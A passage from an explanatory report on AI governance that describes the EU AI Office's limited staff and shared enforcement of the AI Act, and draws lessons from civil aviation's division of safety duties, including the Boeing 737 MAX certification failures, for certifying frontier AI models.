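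The AI Office also has few people for the job. Before the new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Enforcement of some other parts of the AI Act is itself shared. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor each enforce the bans and transparency rules for different AI systems. This division is clear, since each kind of system has one enforcer, but it still fails if some of the parties don't do their part. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their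 contact point for the Act.

### How civil aviation divides the work

States and companies have shared responsibility for civil aviation safety for much longer. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states. A state that does not follow a standard must tell the others how its rules differ.

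National authorities then apply the standards. They certify aircraft designs developed in their country and license the airlines based there, and each pilot holds a licence too. A passenger's safety depends on thousands of people, but for each task someone has a certificate that the authorities can suspend. The UN agency also audits how well states supervise their industries, and the EU bans airlines that it considers unsafe. If a government neglects its duties, its airlines can therefore lose access to foreign airports.

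Like the commission on the 2001 attacks, air crash investigators look for causes rather than blame. However, they describe in detail what each party did, and leave regulators and courts to decide who should pay or lose a licence. This lets pilots and engineers speak more openly, while those at fault can still be held responsible.

The system has failed when the checks were not independent. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and many foreign regulators had largely relied on the American certificate. All three layers of checks depended heavily on information from Boeing, so they shared a blind spot, as in the numerical example.

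Still, the clear division of duties helped afterwards. Regulators could ground the aircraft worldwide within days, and Congress could change the rules for delegating certification. Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the second crash and did not shift the blame to the airline or the pilots.

AI governance could adopt several of aviation's arrangements. One government could certify a frontier model and others could accept its certificate, provided international auditors checked the certifier's work. This would help countries that cannot test models themselves, although the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why at least a few authorities should run their own tests. The small number of AI companies is no obstacle, since two manufacturers make most of the world's large passenger jets.

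Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Aircraft designs change slowly, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks and customers can connect it to new tools. Regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Regulators also wrote many aviation rules in response to crashes, and waiting for accidents would be a terrible way to learn about risks that could kill millions. Aircraft inspectors work from detailed standards that states have agreed, while AI inspectors would have nothing comparable for severe risks until governments finished the thresholds they promised at Seoul.
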